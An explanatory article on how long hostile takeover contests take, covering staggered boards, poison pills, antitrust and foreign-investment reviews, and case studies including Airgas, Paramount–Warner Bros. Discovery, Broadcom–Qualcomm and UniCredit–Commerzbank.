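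The evidence on whether staggered boards are bad for shareholders is mixed. The 2002 study estimated that effective staggered boards reduced returns to the shareholders of these targets by 8 to 10%. But most companies never receive a hostile bid, and their directors may make better long-term decisions if they can't lose control in one bad year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2016) summarises research, using data from 1978 to 2015, that found that adopting a staggered board increased a company's value.

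Most large investors, including BlackRock and Vanguard, came to favour annual elections, as did the main proxy advisers. In 1998, 58% of a large sample of big US companies had staggered boards, but by the mid-2020s only about one in ten S&P 500 companies did. Bidders for the largest companies are therefore much more likely to need only one election than they were in the 1990s. Staggered boards remain common among smaller and newly listed companies. An established Delaware company normally needs a shareholder vote to adopt one, but not to adopt a pill.

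### Air Products and Airgas

Air Products, an industrial gas producer, spent 16 months trying to buy Airgas, which sold gas in cylinders. Airgas had a pill with a 15% limit and a staggered board of nine. The dates and prices come mainly from *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc* (Chandler, 2011), the judge's opinion in the case.

| Date | Event | Days since the first approach |
|---|---|---|
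| 15 October 2009 | Air Products privately proposes $60 a share, paid in its own shares | 0 |
| 17 December | It raises this to $62, up to half in cash | 63 |
| 11 February 2010 | It launches a public tender offer at $60 in cash | 119 |
| 13 May | It files notice of three nominees for the board | 210 |
| 8 July | It raises the offer to $63.50 | 266 |
| 6 September | It raises the offer to $65.50 | 326 |
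| 15 September | Its three nominees win seats | 335 |
| 8 October | A court upholds its attempt to bring the next meeting forward | 358 |
| 23 November | The Delaware Supreme Court reverses that decision | 404 |
| 9 December | It makes a "best and final" offer of $70 | 420 |
| 15 February 2011 | The court upholds the pill and Air Products withdraws | 488 |

Airgas's bylaws originally required an annual meeting by August. In April 2010 the directors gave themselves the power to choose a later date, and they used the extra weeks to publish better results and argue that Air Products's offer was too low. A few days before the vote, Airgas's chief executive, Peter McCausland, and two other directors met about 25 to 30 shareholders. None asked them to accept $65.50, but the shareholders generally thought the two companies should negotiate. The Airgas directors replied that they would negotiate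 if Air Products offered $70 and was willing to go higher.

Air Products won all three seats. McCausland lost his seat, but eight days later the board added a tenth seat and gave it to him. Air Products then had three of the ten directors and needed another election.

Air Products had prepared for this by asking shareholders to move the next annual meeting to January 2011, four months after the last one. The proposed bylaw won a majority of the votes cast, and Chandler upheld it in October. But only 45.8% of all shares entitled to vote supported it, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Airgas, Inc. v. Air Products*. The court struck the bylaw down because it cut the remaining directors' terms by eight months. White & Case's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Bylaw Amendment* (2011) describes this as a "de facto removal" of those directors, which required a 67% vote under Airgas's charter.

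The two rulings, six weeks apart, first weakened staggered boards and then strengthened them again. *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang) used the rulings as a natural experiment, comparing how the share prices of affected companies moved. The price movements suggested that investors thought staggered boards made companies less valuable. Other researchers questioned how robust the result was, and *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value* (Cohen and Wang, 2017) defended it.

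Air Products' last hope was to have the court remove the pill. By the final hearing it was offering $70 per share in cash, and Airgas's directors maintained that the company was worth at least $78 a share. Chandler wrote that he personally thought the pill had served its purpose, because shareholders had had more than a year to hear the board's arguments and see the company's results. But he had to follow earlier Delaware Supreme Court decisions, which accepted that a low offer can threaten a company because shareholders may sell by mistake.

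He also had to consider whether Airgas's defences made a takeover practically impossible. According to Quimbee's *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc*, Air Products could either wait about eight months and try to win three more seats, or call a special meeting and remove the whole board with 67% of the votes. Airgas's directors owned about 11% of the shares, so removing the board would have required the votes of about three quarters of the remaining shares. Chandler considered success realistically attainable and upheld the defences.

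The three directors Air Products had nominated joined the rest of the board in rejecting its $70 offer, and one of them told the other directors, "We have to protect the pill." Air Products had promoted them to shareholders as independent, and once elected they owed their duties to Airgas and all its shareholders. Their opposition to the offer counted in Airgas's favour in court. It also shows that a bidder can win a majority of the seats and still have its offer rejected if the new directors decide the price is too low.

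Air Products dropped its $5.9 billion offer immediately after the ruling, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Airgas hostile takeover saga ends with court ruling* (2011) reported. Airgas's shares closed at $64.35 the next day. In November 2015 the French company Air Liquide agreed to buy Airgas for $143 a share in cash, and the purchase closed in May 2016. Shareholders who kept their shares received slightly more than twice Air Products' final offer after about five years, while the S&P 500 rose roughly 54%. Airgas's directors were right that the company could be worth much more than $70. But Circon's directors resisted for two years and their shareholders got less, so the Airgas result doesn't show that resistance usually benefits shareholders.

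### Recent contests and the SEC's proposals

In a proxy fight at Air Products in January 2025, shareholders elected three of the four board candidates nominated by the investment firm Mantle Ridge and voted out the chief executive, Seifi Ghasemi. In May 2025 another activist investor, Elliott, won two of the four seats up for election at the oil refiner Phillips 66, and the company's candidates won the other two. Phillips 66 has a staggered board, so Elliott could not have won a majority that day even if shareholders had elected all its candidates.

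Neither investor was trying to buy the company. The same is true in most proxy fights, and many end before the vote with a settlement that gives the investor a seat or two. A hostile bidder can't use such a settlement to cancel a pill unless the board also agrees to sell. In January 2026 Paramount said it would nominate directors at Warner Bros. Discovery to support its hostile offer. Warner's board accepted an improved offer the following month, so the contest never reached a vote. Because Paramount raised its price while threatening a vote, it's hard to say how much each contributed to the board's decision.

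The SEC proposed several changes to its proxy rules in 2026, but few would affect contests for control. Companies holding a routine vote can send shareholders a short notice and put the documents online, but must deliver the full documents for a merger vote. A July proposal would end the exception for mergers, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Regulation E-Delivery to Modernize Electronic Communications* (2026). This could make the final merger cheaper for a bidder that has already won over or replaced the board, but it wouldn't bring forward the election of directors.

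The SEC also wants to abolish the federal rule on shareholder proposals, as PolicyRisk's *Regulation 14A Extended for Shareholder Voting Info* notes. That rule lets investors put proposals in the company's own proxy statement. A hostile bidder doesn't depend on the rule, because it nominates directors under the company's bylaws and sends out its own proxy statement.

SEC staff guidance issued in 2026 may require bidders to take more care. Goodwin's *SEC Launches Rule Proposal to Enable Expanded Use of Electronic Delivery* (2026) reports that the guidance covers cash-settled derivatives and who counts as a participant in a proxy campaign and so must be identified in the proxy statement. ESG Dive reports that the SEC also plans to change some filing and procedural requirements for proxy campaigns and shareholder meetings to reduce their cost. Depending on the details, these changes could matter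 more than the guidance. Shorter filing periods would help a bidder only if they made the vote happen sooner, and the company's bylaws and state law determine most of the wait for the meeting.

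## Government approvals and the wait before closing

A bidder may persuade the holders of most of the target's shares to accept its offer, or win most of the seats on the target's board, and still have no right to complete the purchase. Governments review large acquisitions in advance, mainly to protect competition and national security, and buying before the review ends is usually illegal. Bidders therefore make their offers conditional on approval. Several reviews can run at once, and the bidder must wait for the slowest one before taking control.

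### US premerger notification

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, a buyer must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice before a purchase that would raise its holding in another company above a set value, which is $133.9 million in 2026. For holdings of up to $535.5 million, the requirement applies only if the companies also exceed certain sizes, which most public companies do.

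The buyer then waits 30 days, or 15 if it is making a cash tender offer. During this wait, the agency handling the case can issue a "second request", a demand for documents and data. This extends the wait until 30 days after the companies comply, or 10 days after in a cash tender offer. If the agency still objects, it has to ask a court to stop the purchase.

The target of a hostile bid can't extend the waiting period by refusing to cooperate or responding late. In a tender offer, the period starts when the bidder files, and after a second request for information, its length depends only on when the bidder answers. The target must still file its own form and answer questions.

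The $133.9 million threshold counts every share the buyer would hold, so a toehold can reach it. In the example company, whose 100 million shares trade at $20, the bidder can buy about 6.7% before it has to notify the agencies. It must then also notify the company and wait 30 days before buying more. By that point it has passed 5% and has to reveal itself to the SEC anyway. But the threshold is less than 5% of any company worth more than about $2.7 billion, and only 0.7% of one worth $20 billion. A large target can therefore learn of a bidder from the antitrust notice long before securities law requires the bidder to disclose its stake.

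An exemption covers stakes of up to 10% held solely as an investment, but someone planning a takeover can't honestly claim it. In 2016 the activist investor ValueAct paid $11 million to settle claims that it had misused the exemption. Cash-settled derivatives don't count towards the threshold.

In February 2025 the agencies introduced a much longer notification form, which the FTC estimated would take an extra 68 hours on average to prepare. A federal court in Texas struck it down in February 2026, and the FTC went back to the old form the next month, after an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling. The old form takes bidders less time to prepare, but the wait after filing is the same.

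### Europe, foreign buyers and banks

The European Commission reviews acquisitions in which the companies have large sales in the EU. Its first phase takes 25 working days, or 35 if the buyer offers concessions, and most cases end there. If the Commission has serious doubts, it opens a second phase of 90 working days, which extensions can lengthen to 125. At their longest, the two phases total 160 working days, or about seven and a half months. The Commission can also pause the deadline if the companies are slow to supply information, and buyers often spend months discussing draft filings with its staff before the first phase begins.

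EU law makes an exception for public bids by letting the bidder buy shares before the Commission decides, as long as it notifies the Commission promptly. The bidder generally may not vote those shares, so it could own 67% of the target and still be unable to elect any directors.

Many countries separately review purchases by foreigners. In the US, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation. It can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances, and the President then has 15 days to decide. The whole process can take up to 120 days, but it starts again if the companies withdraw their notice and refile it with the committee's consent. They often do this to get more time to negotiate conditions.

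A bank's supervisor must approve its large owners. In the EU, a buyer needs approval before its stake reaches 10%, and again at 20%, 30% and 50%. The supervisor has 60 working days to decide after receiving a complete application, and can pause that period for another 20, or 30 for some buyers, such as those outside the EU. The European Central Bank used this procedure to rule on UniCredit's stake in Commerzbank. In the US, a buyer of 10% or more of a listed bank's votes generally has to give the bank's supervisor 60 days' notice, which the supervisor can extend.

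| Review | First stage | If the authority needs longer |
|---|---|---|
| US antitrust, cash tender offer | 15 days | Until 10 days after the bidder complies |
| US antitrust, merger | 30 days | Until 30 days after both companies comply |
| EU antitrust | 25 to 35 working days | Another 90 to 125 working days |
| US foreign investment | 45 days | Another 45 to 75 days |
| EU bank ownership | 60 working days | A pause of up to 20 or 30 working days |

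The two US antitrust rows have no fixed maximum. How long they last depends partly on how quickly the companies can produce the documents.

### What an investigation adds

*How do Acquirers Choose between Mergers and Tender Offers?* (Offenberg and Pirinsky, 2015) found that a second request or a similar extended review added 114 days, after adjusting for how the buyer paid, whether it had competition and other differences. The study covers 308 completed acquisitions between listed US companies (213 mergers and 95 tender offers), all announced between 2007 and 2010. It leaves out banks and utilities.

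An earlier study they cite found that second requests took an average of 157 days to resolve. The two figures are compatible because even a deal without an investigation takes weeks or months to close, and part of the investigation overlaps with that time.

The 114 days may underestimate the delay a hostile bidder risks, because the sample includes only completed acquisitions. It leaves out purchases that regulators stopped and those that buyers gave up on while waiting. The figure may also overestimate the delay that investigation alone causes, since investigated deals tend to be complicated in other ways. And 99% of the tender offers were friendly, so the figure describes companies that mostly wanted to help each other finish.

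The delay also affects which kind of deal a buyer chooses. In this sample, tender offers closed about 65 days sooner than mergers; the adjusted difference was 35 days. In Offenberg and Pirinsky's model, buyers pay more for that speed because a buyer in a hurry reveals that others may want the company too. The target then raises the lowest value it will accept from *v*<sub>L</sub> to *v*<sub>H</sub>. If there is no rival, a tender offer makes sense only if *c* > *v*<sub>H</sub> − *v*<sub>L</sub>, where *c* is the value lost while waiting for a merger.

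Suppose the example company's shareholders would accept $23 a share in a merger but want $24 in a tender offer. The difference on 95 million shares is $95 million, so the bidder should choose the tender offer only if the merger's extra delay would cost it more than that. If regulators will hold up both kinds of deal for months, the tender offer saves little time and isn't worth the higher price. Consistent with this, deals with extended reviews were less likely to be tender offers.

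A hostile bidder can't choose a merger, because a merger needs the consent of the target's board. It may instead launch a tender offer that it knows can't close for months, partly to put pressure on the board and partly to start the antitrust waiting period.

### Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery

Paramount Skydance used a tender offer in this way to win Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of the Warner film studio, HBO and CNN. Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison, first proposed a deal privately in September 2025, at $19 a share, and raised his price several times. In early December Warner agreed instead to sell its studio and streaming business to Netflix. Paramount responded with a hostile offer of $30 a share in cash for the whole company.

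| Date | Event | Days since the hostile offer |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | Paramount makes its first private proposal | −85 |
| 8 December | It launches a tender offer at $30 a share | 0 |
| 23 December | The Justice Department issues a second request | 15 |
| 19 February 2026 | The statutory waiting period ends | 73 |
| 27 February | Warner signs a merger agreement at $31 a share | 81 |
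| 12 June | The Justice Department closes its investigation | 186 |
| 13 July | Twelve states sue to block the merger | 217 |
| 21 September | The states agree to settle | 287 |
| 30 September | A federal judge approves the settlement | 296 |
| 6 October | The purchase closes | 302 |

The first 73 days of Paramount's bid for Warner Bros. Discovery show how the US waiting period works for a cash tender offer. According to TheWrap's *Paramount Says Warner Bros. Discovery Takeover Bid Has Cleared a US Antitrust*, the initial wait was due to end on 23 December, but a second request for information extended it until 10 days after Paramount complied. The wait ended on 19 February, so Paramount must have complied on about 9 February, 48 days after receiving the request. The law therefore imposed only 25 of the 73 days, and Paramount spent the other 48 gathering documents. A bidder that could have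 gathered them in a day would have reached the end of the waiting period in the first week of January.

Even after the waiting period ended, the Justice Department could keep investigating and sue at any time before closing, according to Reuters' *Paramount’s US antitrust waiting period ends for Warner Bros Discovery bids*. Paramount could say that no US statute stood in its way, but it still had no signed merger agreement with Warner, as Curcio noted in *Paramount Skydance Says DOJ Waiting Period Has Expired* (2026).

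Eight days later, Paramount had an agreement. Warner's board had repeatedly preferred Netflix, but ABC News' *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (2026) reports that Netflix withdrew once Paramount raised its offer to $31 a share. Artvoice's *Paramount Is Cleared To Acquire Warner Bros Discovery* dates the signing to 27 February. Warner's shareholders approved the merger in the spring. Both the board and the shareholders had then agreed to the deal, but Paramount still had to wait months for control.

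The Department of Justice closed its investigation on 12 June after concluding that the merger was unlikely to harm competition. It had collected more than two million documents from the two companies. The department said the investigation lasted eight months, which would mean it began in October 2025, while Paramount was still making private proposals.

The states could sue anyway, because US law lets them challenge a merger that the federal government has cleared. State officials said the Trump administration had largely abandoned antitrust enforcement, while Paramount's executives and allies called the case a campaign stunt by Democratic attorneys general, according to 10News' *States sue to block Paramount’s Warner Bros. Discovery takeover*. The states asked the companies not to close until the case was over and said they would seek a court order if the companies refused. This threat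 was credible because a similar group of states had already persuaded a judge to pause the sale of the broadcaster Tegna to its rival Nexstar.

The states settled with Paramount before the trial, which was due in March, so they never had to prove their case. Los Angeles Times' *Paramount, attorneys general settle lawsuit, clearing a path for Warner Bros. merger* (2026) reported that from 1 October Paramount owed Warner's shareholders a "ticking fee" of 25 cents a share for each quarter of delay. Advanced Television's *US states attempt to block Paramount's WBD buy* (2026) put this at roughly $650 million a quarter, or about $7 million a day. If Paramount had waited for the trial, the fee alone would have passed $1 billion by the beginning of March. Paramount also faced a $7 billion break fee if it missed a final deadline of 4 June.

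In the settlement, Paramount promised to release at least 30 films a year in cinemas for two years and 32 a year for the following three. It also agreed to spend $1.5 billion on US film and television production over five years and to negotiate separately for the two companies' cable channels. TheWrap's *Judge Approves Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger Settlement* reports that Paramount must pay $30 million for each film it falls short of the target, and that other breaches could force it to sell channels such as Comedy Central. Paramount did not have to sell any business in advance. Critics called the promises weak, and the judge also had questions about them, but Xinhua's *U.S. federal judge clears way for Paramount-Warner merger after approving states' settlement* (2026) reports that she found no legal violation that would let her reject them.

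The deal closed 302 days after the hostile offer. Winning over Warner's board and outlasting Netflix took the first 81 days (27%), and the other 221 (73%) came after the agreement. Measured from the first private proposal, the whole contest took 387 days, 57% of them after the agreement.

Of those 221 days, 105 passed before the Justice Department finished its investigation, another 31 before the states sued, 79 before the judge approved the settlement and 6 before closing. Some of the delay would have happened without any antitrust investigation, because a shareholder vote on a merger typically takes about two months to arrange, as Offenberg and Pirinsky note. The lawsuit's 79 days also overlapped with the wait for the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting. It didn't approve Paramount's plan to let foreign investors own nearly half of the merged company until mid-September.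 Without the lawsuit, Paramount might have closed in the summer, but the Ellisons might then have had to provide more of the money themselves.

### Broadcom and Qualcomm

Paramount had to wait for governments and make concessions to them. Broadcom, a chipmaker then legally based in Singapore, bid for Qualcomm, but a government order blocked the bid a week after shareholders had been due to vote.

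On 6 November 2017, Broadcom offered $70 a share for Qualcomm, an American maker of mobile phone chips. The bid was worth about $130 billion including debt and would have been the largest technology takeover in history. Qualcomm's board rejected it a week later. All of Qualcomm's directors stood for election every year, so Broadcom nominated its own candidates for the annual meeting on 6 March 2018. Broadcom raised its offer to $82 in February, then cut it to $79 after Qualcomm agreed to pay more for another chipmaker, NXP.

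In late January Qualcomm had asked CFIUS to examine the bid. On 4 March, two days before the meeting, the committee ordered Qualcomm to postpone the vote by 30 days. Press reports suggested that Broadcom's candidates were ahead. The committee feared that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research spending, which would help Chinese companies such as Huawei lead in 5G, then the next generation of mobile networks.

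Broadcom was already planning to move its legal home to the US, where most of its shareholders were, and it tried to speed up the move so that it would no longer count as a foreign buyer. On 12 March, 126 days after the offer, President Trump prohibited the takeover and disqualified Broadcom's candidates. Broadcom withdrew two days later.

The committee objected to Broadcom itself as the buyer, so a higher price could not have answered the objection. In other contests involving a government, the bidder can usually negotiate something, such as the sale of a division. Broadcom also could not test its support among shareholders. The order came only eight days after the committee had postponed the vote, so a government that wants to stop a bid can act much faster than its statutory limits suggest.

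### What a bidder can do about the wait

Filing early saved Paramount the most time. The Justice Department cleared the deal 186 days after the tender offer began but only 105 days after the merger agreement. If Paramount had waited for the agreement before filing and the review had taken as long, clearance would have come on 1 September. Before filing, a bidder can also collect the documents regulators are likely to ask for, so that it can answer a second request quickly.

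Concessions can shorten an investigation if they address the authority's objection. A bidder that owns a competing business can offer to sell it, ideally with a buyer already lined up. But the bidder then gives up part of what made the takeover valuable, and an early offer may lead the authority to ask for more. Paramount also applied political pressure by threatening to leave California, and the state's governor pressed the attorney general to settle, according to the Los Angeles Times. It's hard to say how much the pressure contributed alongside the concessions.

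Shareholders and the target's board are less willing to accept an offer that might fail or take a year to pay, so bidders offer break fees and ticking fees. A break fee compensates the target if regulators block the deal, and a ticking fee pays its shareholders for delay. Paramount added a ticking fee to its hostile offer for Warner Bros. in February 2026. According to MLex's *Paramount enhances offer for Warner Bros., certifies compliance with DOJ's request* (2026), the fee would at first have applied only after 31 December. In the final agreement, it began three months earlier. The fee made the offer more attractive to Warner's board, but it later gave the states more bargaining power because they knew what each day of delay would cost Paramount.

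A bidder cannot make an authority finish before its deadline, though US antitrust agencies sometimes end the first waiting period early. It also cannot stop another authority from opening its own case, as the states did a month after the Justice Department had finished. The bidder has to keep its financing available throughout. At the 1% a year assumed earlier for the example company, keeping $2.375 billion available for 221 days would cost about $14 million.

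While it waits, the bidder can plan how to combine the two businesses, but it can't start running the target. In January 2025 three American oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million penalty because the buyer had taken over some of the target's decisions, including its drilling plans, before the waiting period ended.

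## How long whole contests take, and how much of it is waiting

A completed takeover of a US company takes about three months on average from the first public bid. But Paramount needed 302 days for Warner Bros. Discovery, and Air Products gave up on Airgas after 488 days. The average comes mostly from friendly deals that succeeded, so it is a poor guide to how long a hostile bidder has to keep going. Dividing a single contest into its moves and waits is more informative.

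### Average durations

Betton, Eckbo and Thorburn, the economists who studied toeholds, also measured 25,166 successful contests for US targets between 1980 and 2005. The mean time from the first public bid for control to completion was about 65 trading days, or 13 weeks, according to Calcagno, de Bodt and Demidova's *Takeover Duration and Negotiation Process* (2017). The database they used records a merger as complete when the target's shareholders approve it, so some of these buyers may still have been waiting for regulators.

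Smaller studies give similar results. Calcagno and colleagues cite a mean of 65.4 trading days for 70 international takeovers of US companies between 1985 and 1990, and 96 days for 2,389 cross-border deals between 1981 and 2001.

Other estimates are longer. Bhagat, Dong and colleagues (2005) write in *Do tender offers create value?* that contests often last three to six months. They also cite research that followed share prices from 20 days before the announcement until the deal closed, which took 142 days on average, or 122 from the announcement. If these are trading days, as is usual in research on share prices, the average deal took nearly six months. Part of the difference from the shorter estimates may come from counting until the deal closed instead of until shareholders approved it.

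Among acquisitions between listed US companies from 1994 to 2011, hostile deals took longer to complete, and so did mergers, larger deals and deals paid for in shares. These features often occur together, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from hostility. There is also little research on how long hostile takeovers take. Ma (2024), in *The Influence of Intervention Decisions*, a doctoral thesis on the subject, notes that earlier work concentrated on friendly takeovers.

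All these figures measure time from the public announcement, but the two sides have often been talking for months by then. Calcagno and colleagues cite an average of about six months for this private phase. If the public phase then takes three months, an outsider sees only the last third of the deal.

In their model, the private phase has no natural length because the longer the bidder negotiates, the more it learns about the target's value, but the more likely a rival is to appear. The model best matched 870 real negotiations when the chance of a new rival was about 10% a month. At that rate, the bidder has a 47% chance of facing at least one within six months. The paper is preliminary and covers negotiations, so it offers little evidence about bidders whose targets refuse to talk. Those bidders spend the private phase buying shares and arranging loans instead.

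### What the averages leave out

An average of completed takeovers omits failed bids. *Target revaluation after failed takeover attempts*, by Malmendier, Opp and Saidi, covers failed bids for US companies between 1980 and 2008. These ended 60 days after the announcement on average, sooner than successful bids, so including them would shorten the average slightly. But the sample excludes contests with rival bidders and those that lasted more than 250 trading days. Air Products' tender offer for Airgas would have just exceeded that limit.

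Even a complete list of failed bids wouldn't show how long the failed bidders would have needed to win. Suppose eight of ten bidders win after 65 days, and the other two give up after 60 days but would have won after 400. The successful bids average 65 days and all ten average 64. If the two had carried on until they won, the average would have been 132 days. Someone estimating how long a plan must last needs that 132-day figure, which nobody can observe because the two bidders gave up.

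A failed bid may also be only the start of a longer contest. In the study by Malmendier and colleagues, half the targets had received a successful bid within five years, compared with a fifth of similar companies. The eventual buyer may be a different company from the first bidder, as it was at Airgas.

GAO's *Hostile Corporate Takeovers* (1988), a fact sheet by the audit agency of the US Congress, followed 32 hostile tender offers made in 1985. The bidder won 12 of them, a white knight bought the target in 10, and the other 10 targets stayed independent. A database of completed deals would include 22 of these contests, 10 of them with a white knight as the buyer.

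A few long contests can raise an average a lot. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin calculated that Australian takeover offers in 2021 took 94 days on average, or 70 days without one bidding war that lasted 232 days. These figures imply a sample of only about seven offers.

Another problem is that "hostile" can be defined in more than one way. *Hostile Takeovers?* compared four ways of identifying hostile bids among 2,346 offers for US companies between 1975 and 1996.

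| What counts as hostile | Offers | Share of those classified |
|---|---|---|
| The financial press called the bid hostile | 174 | 7% |
| A commercial database recorded an unsolicited offer that managers resisted | 300 | 22% |
| The bidder named a price without negotiating first | 990 | 42% |
| Someone disclosed an intent to seek control, or rumours spread, in the year before the bid | 1,043 | 44% |

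The database covered only 1,389 of the offers. The first two measures are both supposed to identify resistance, but their correlation was 0.50. Correlations with the last measure were between 0.15 and 0.21.

One explanation is that whether a deal looks hostile depends on when the public finds out about it. A deal looks friendly if the two companies argue in private for five months and then announce an agreement, but the same deal looks hostile if the bidder publishes its proposal in the second month to put pressure on the board. Many bids that look hostile at first end in a negotiated agreement, and a researcher who classifies deals by how they ended will count them as friendly. The slowest friendly deals and the quickest hostile ones may therefore be misclassified.

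Size also distorts the comparison. The typical target in bids that the press called hostile had a market value of $434 million, compared with $100 million in the whole sample.

### UniCredit and Commerzbank

UniCredit's pursuit of Commerzbank shows how much of a long contest can consist of chosen waits, periods in which the bidder could have made its next move but didn't. Most of the dates below come from Reuters' *Der Kampf um die Commerzbank* (2026).

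| Date | Day | Event | Move | Wait until the next entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2024 | 0 | UniCredit buys 4.5% from the German government and holds 9% | 1 | 12 days, chosen |
| 23 September | 12 | Derivatives raise its position to 21% | 2 | 86 days, chosen |
| 18 December | 98 | More derivatives raise it to about 28% | 3 | 86 days, imposed |
| 14 March 2025 | 184 | The European Central Bank (ECB) allows a direct stake of up to 29.9% | | 187 days, chosen |
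| 17 September | 371 | UniCredit has converted derivatives into shares and controls 29% | 4 | 180 days, chosen |
| 16 March 2026 | 551 | It announces an offer for all the shares | 5 | 50 days, mixed |
| 5 May | 601 | It publishes the offer document | | 64 days, imposed |
| 8 July | 665 | The final count gives it access to almost 50% | | 99 days, imposed |
| 15 October | 764 | The ECB clears the takeover | | 35 days, imposed |
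| 19 November | 799 | The German government accepts it in return for eight commitments | 6 | 7 days, imposed |
| 26 November | 806 | The last approval arrives and UniCredit requests a shareholders' meeting | 7 | 70 days, imposed |
| 4 February 2027 | 876 | Shareholders are due to vote on the supervisory board | | |

UniCredit made seven moves in 876 days. It chose to wait for 465 of those days (53%) and had to wait for 361 (41%). The remaining 50 days were a mix of both, because UniCredit had to write an offer document and the German regulator had to check it.

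This division depends heavily on whether the 187 days after the ECB's permission count as imposed or chosen. UniCredit still needed other approvals before it could convert its derivatives, including one from the German competition authority, according to Retail Banker International. It then converted them in stages, the first of which raised its direct stake from about 10% to 20%, according to Black Belt News Network's *UniCredit gets ECB nod on Commerzbank stake, but delays merger decision*. Counting the 187 days as imposed raises the imposed share to 63% and lowers the chosen share to 32%.

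They count as chosen here because UniCredit didn't need those shares to make an offer, and it said it was in no hurry. On the day of the ECB's decision, it announced that it would probably not decide on a merger until well after the end of 2025, according to ANSA's *ECB authorizes UniCredit to up Commerzbank stake to 29.9%* (2025). Five days later, Orcel said he could wait until the end of 2027, or sell the stake. UniCredit was also bidding for an Italian rival, Banco BPM, and had said that bid took priority. It dropped the bid in July 2025.

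Waiting let UniCredit see how politics and Commerzbank's results developed before committing to an offer. It also gave Commerzbank time to make itself more expensive. Commerzbank announced 3,900 job cuts in February 2025 and another 3,000 in May 2026, partly to raise its profits and share price. Its *UniCredit requests convening of an extraordinary general meeting* (2026) reports that the bank's share price has risen by nearly 200% since October 2024. That rise made the shares UniCredit already had more valuable, but UniCredit had to pay more for the rest.

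The offer in March 2026 was unusually low. UniCredit expected to give 0.485 of its own shares for each Commerzbank share. That valued a Commerzbank share at €30.80, only 4% above the latest market price, according to the Italian news agency Radiocor. UniCredit wanted its stake to pass 30%. In Germany, a bidder that passes that threshold through a voluntary offer to all shareholders doesn't have to make a mandatory one afterwards, so it can keep buying on the market. Reuters adds that Orcel also wanted to force Commerzbank to negotiate. The two sides held talks, but Commerzbank broke them off on 7 April.

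Despite the low price, UniCredit ended up with 47.59% of the shares. It owned 26.77% directly, had contracts that entitled it to another 3.22%, and received the remaining 17.6% from shareholders who tendered their shares (UniCredit, 2026). UniCredit reported at the time that shareholders had tendered 12.51% by the first deadline in June. German law then gives those who held back another two weeks to tender.

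Ordinary investors seem to have tendered very few of these shares. Commerzbank (2026) estimated that only 2.7% of its institutional and retail investors had tendered. Most of the tendered shares probably came from banks, because UniCredit had signed derivative contracts with investment banks that could give it access to more shares. Signing those contracts was also UniCredit's decision, and counting each contract as a separate move would bring the total above seven.

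UniCredit still couldn't vote the tendered shares in July. It waited 141 days for the remaining approvals, the last of which came from Poland, where Commerzbank owns most of a large bank. Meanwhile, it negotiated with the German government. Finance minister Lars Klingbeil set out his conditions on 14 September and reached a deal with Orcel 66 days later. The talks didn't lengthen the contest, because the Polish approval arrived a week after they ended.

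In the agreement, UniCredit promised, among other things, to keep Commerzbank listed on the stock exchange and to base the merged German bank in Frankfurt. The government, which still owned about 13% of Commerzbank, gave up its right to name representatives to the supervisory board, according to Europa Press' *UniCredit solicita a Commerzbank convocar junta extraordinaria* (2026). The 2009 rescue contract had reserved two seats for them, Business Standard reported in July. Because the government gave up this right, the agreement counts as a move as well as a concession.

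UniCredit had until 7 December 2026 to deliver its new shares to the holders who had tendered. In March it had expected to finish by the first half of 2027, so the approvals came faster than it had planned for. The timetable for the board was also on course. On 9 November, dpa-AFX's *Unicredit will bei Commerzbank schnell das Kommando übernehmen* reported that Orcel wanted the meeting in the first quarter of 2027.

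On 3 December Commerzbank granted the request. Commerzbank's *UniCredit requests separate votes at the extraordinary general meeting* (2026) puts UniCredit's share of the voting rights at 47.64% once the offer is complete, below the 49.65% UniCredit calculated in July. The lower figure appears to leave out the 3.22% held through contracts. The statement also explains why UniCredit wants votes of no confidence, even though they can't dismiss anybody by themselves. Under German law, if a manager loses such a vote, the supervisory board has good cause to dismiss them, so a new supervisory board could do so at once.

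The vote won't complete the takeover either. Orcel has said that Commerzbank could merge with HypoVereinsbank, UniCredit's German subsidiary, from 2028, more than three years after the first purchase.

This contest would last 266 days in a database that measures from the announced offer to the delivery of the shares. It lasts 876 days if measured from UniCredit's purchase of the government's shares in September 2024 to the vote. The true start was earlier still, because UniCredit already had half of its 9% stake when it made that purchase.

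### Weeks, months or years

The table compares five other contests, each timed from its first public proposal. They are famous cases, so they show how contests can differ but not how often each kind occurs.

| Contest | Start | End | Days | Outcome | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Yahoo | 1 February 2008 | 3 May 2008 | 92 | Microsoft withdrew | Bargaining over the price, 92 days |
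| Vodafone and Mannesmann | 14 November 1999 | 12 April 2000 | 150 | Agreed on day 81 | Bargaining over the price, 81 days |
| InBev and Anheuser-Busch | 11 June 2008 | 18 November 2008 | 160 | Agreed on day 32 | Shareholder votes and antitrust, 128 days |
| BBVA and Sabadell | 30 April 2024 | 16 October 2025 | 534 | Too few shareholders accepted | Approvals before the offer opened, 484 days |
| Oracle and PeopleSoft | 6 June 2003 | 7 January 2005 | 581 | Agreed on day 556 | US and EU competition cases, 508 days |

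A board gives in within weeks if the bidder can replace it quickly and offers a price shareholders want. IBM won Lotus's agreement in less than a week by asking shareholders to remove the directors by written consent. The Belgian brewer InBev used the same threat against Anheuser-Busch, the American maker of Budweiser, which had recently given up its staggered board. InBev asked a Delaware court to confirm that shareholders could remove every director without waiting for a meeting. It also raised its price from $65 to $70 a share, and the board agreed after 32 days. The two companies needed another 128 days to hold shareholder votes and satisfy US antitrust authorities.

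Contests often last several months because the two sides can't agree on a price. Vodafone, a British mobile phone company, first offered 43.7 of its own shares for each share of Mannesmann, a German rival, and ended up offering 58.96, an increase of 35%. Mannesmann's board had no poison pill to stop shareholders from accepting, so both sides spent the winter campaigning for shareholders' support. Regulators added another 69 days but didn't affect who won.

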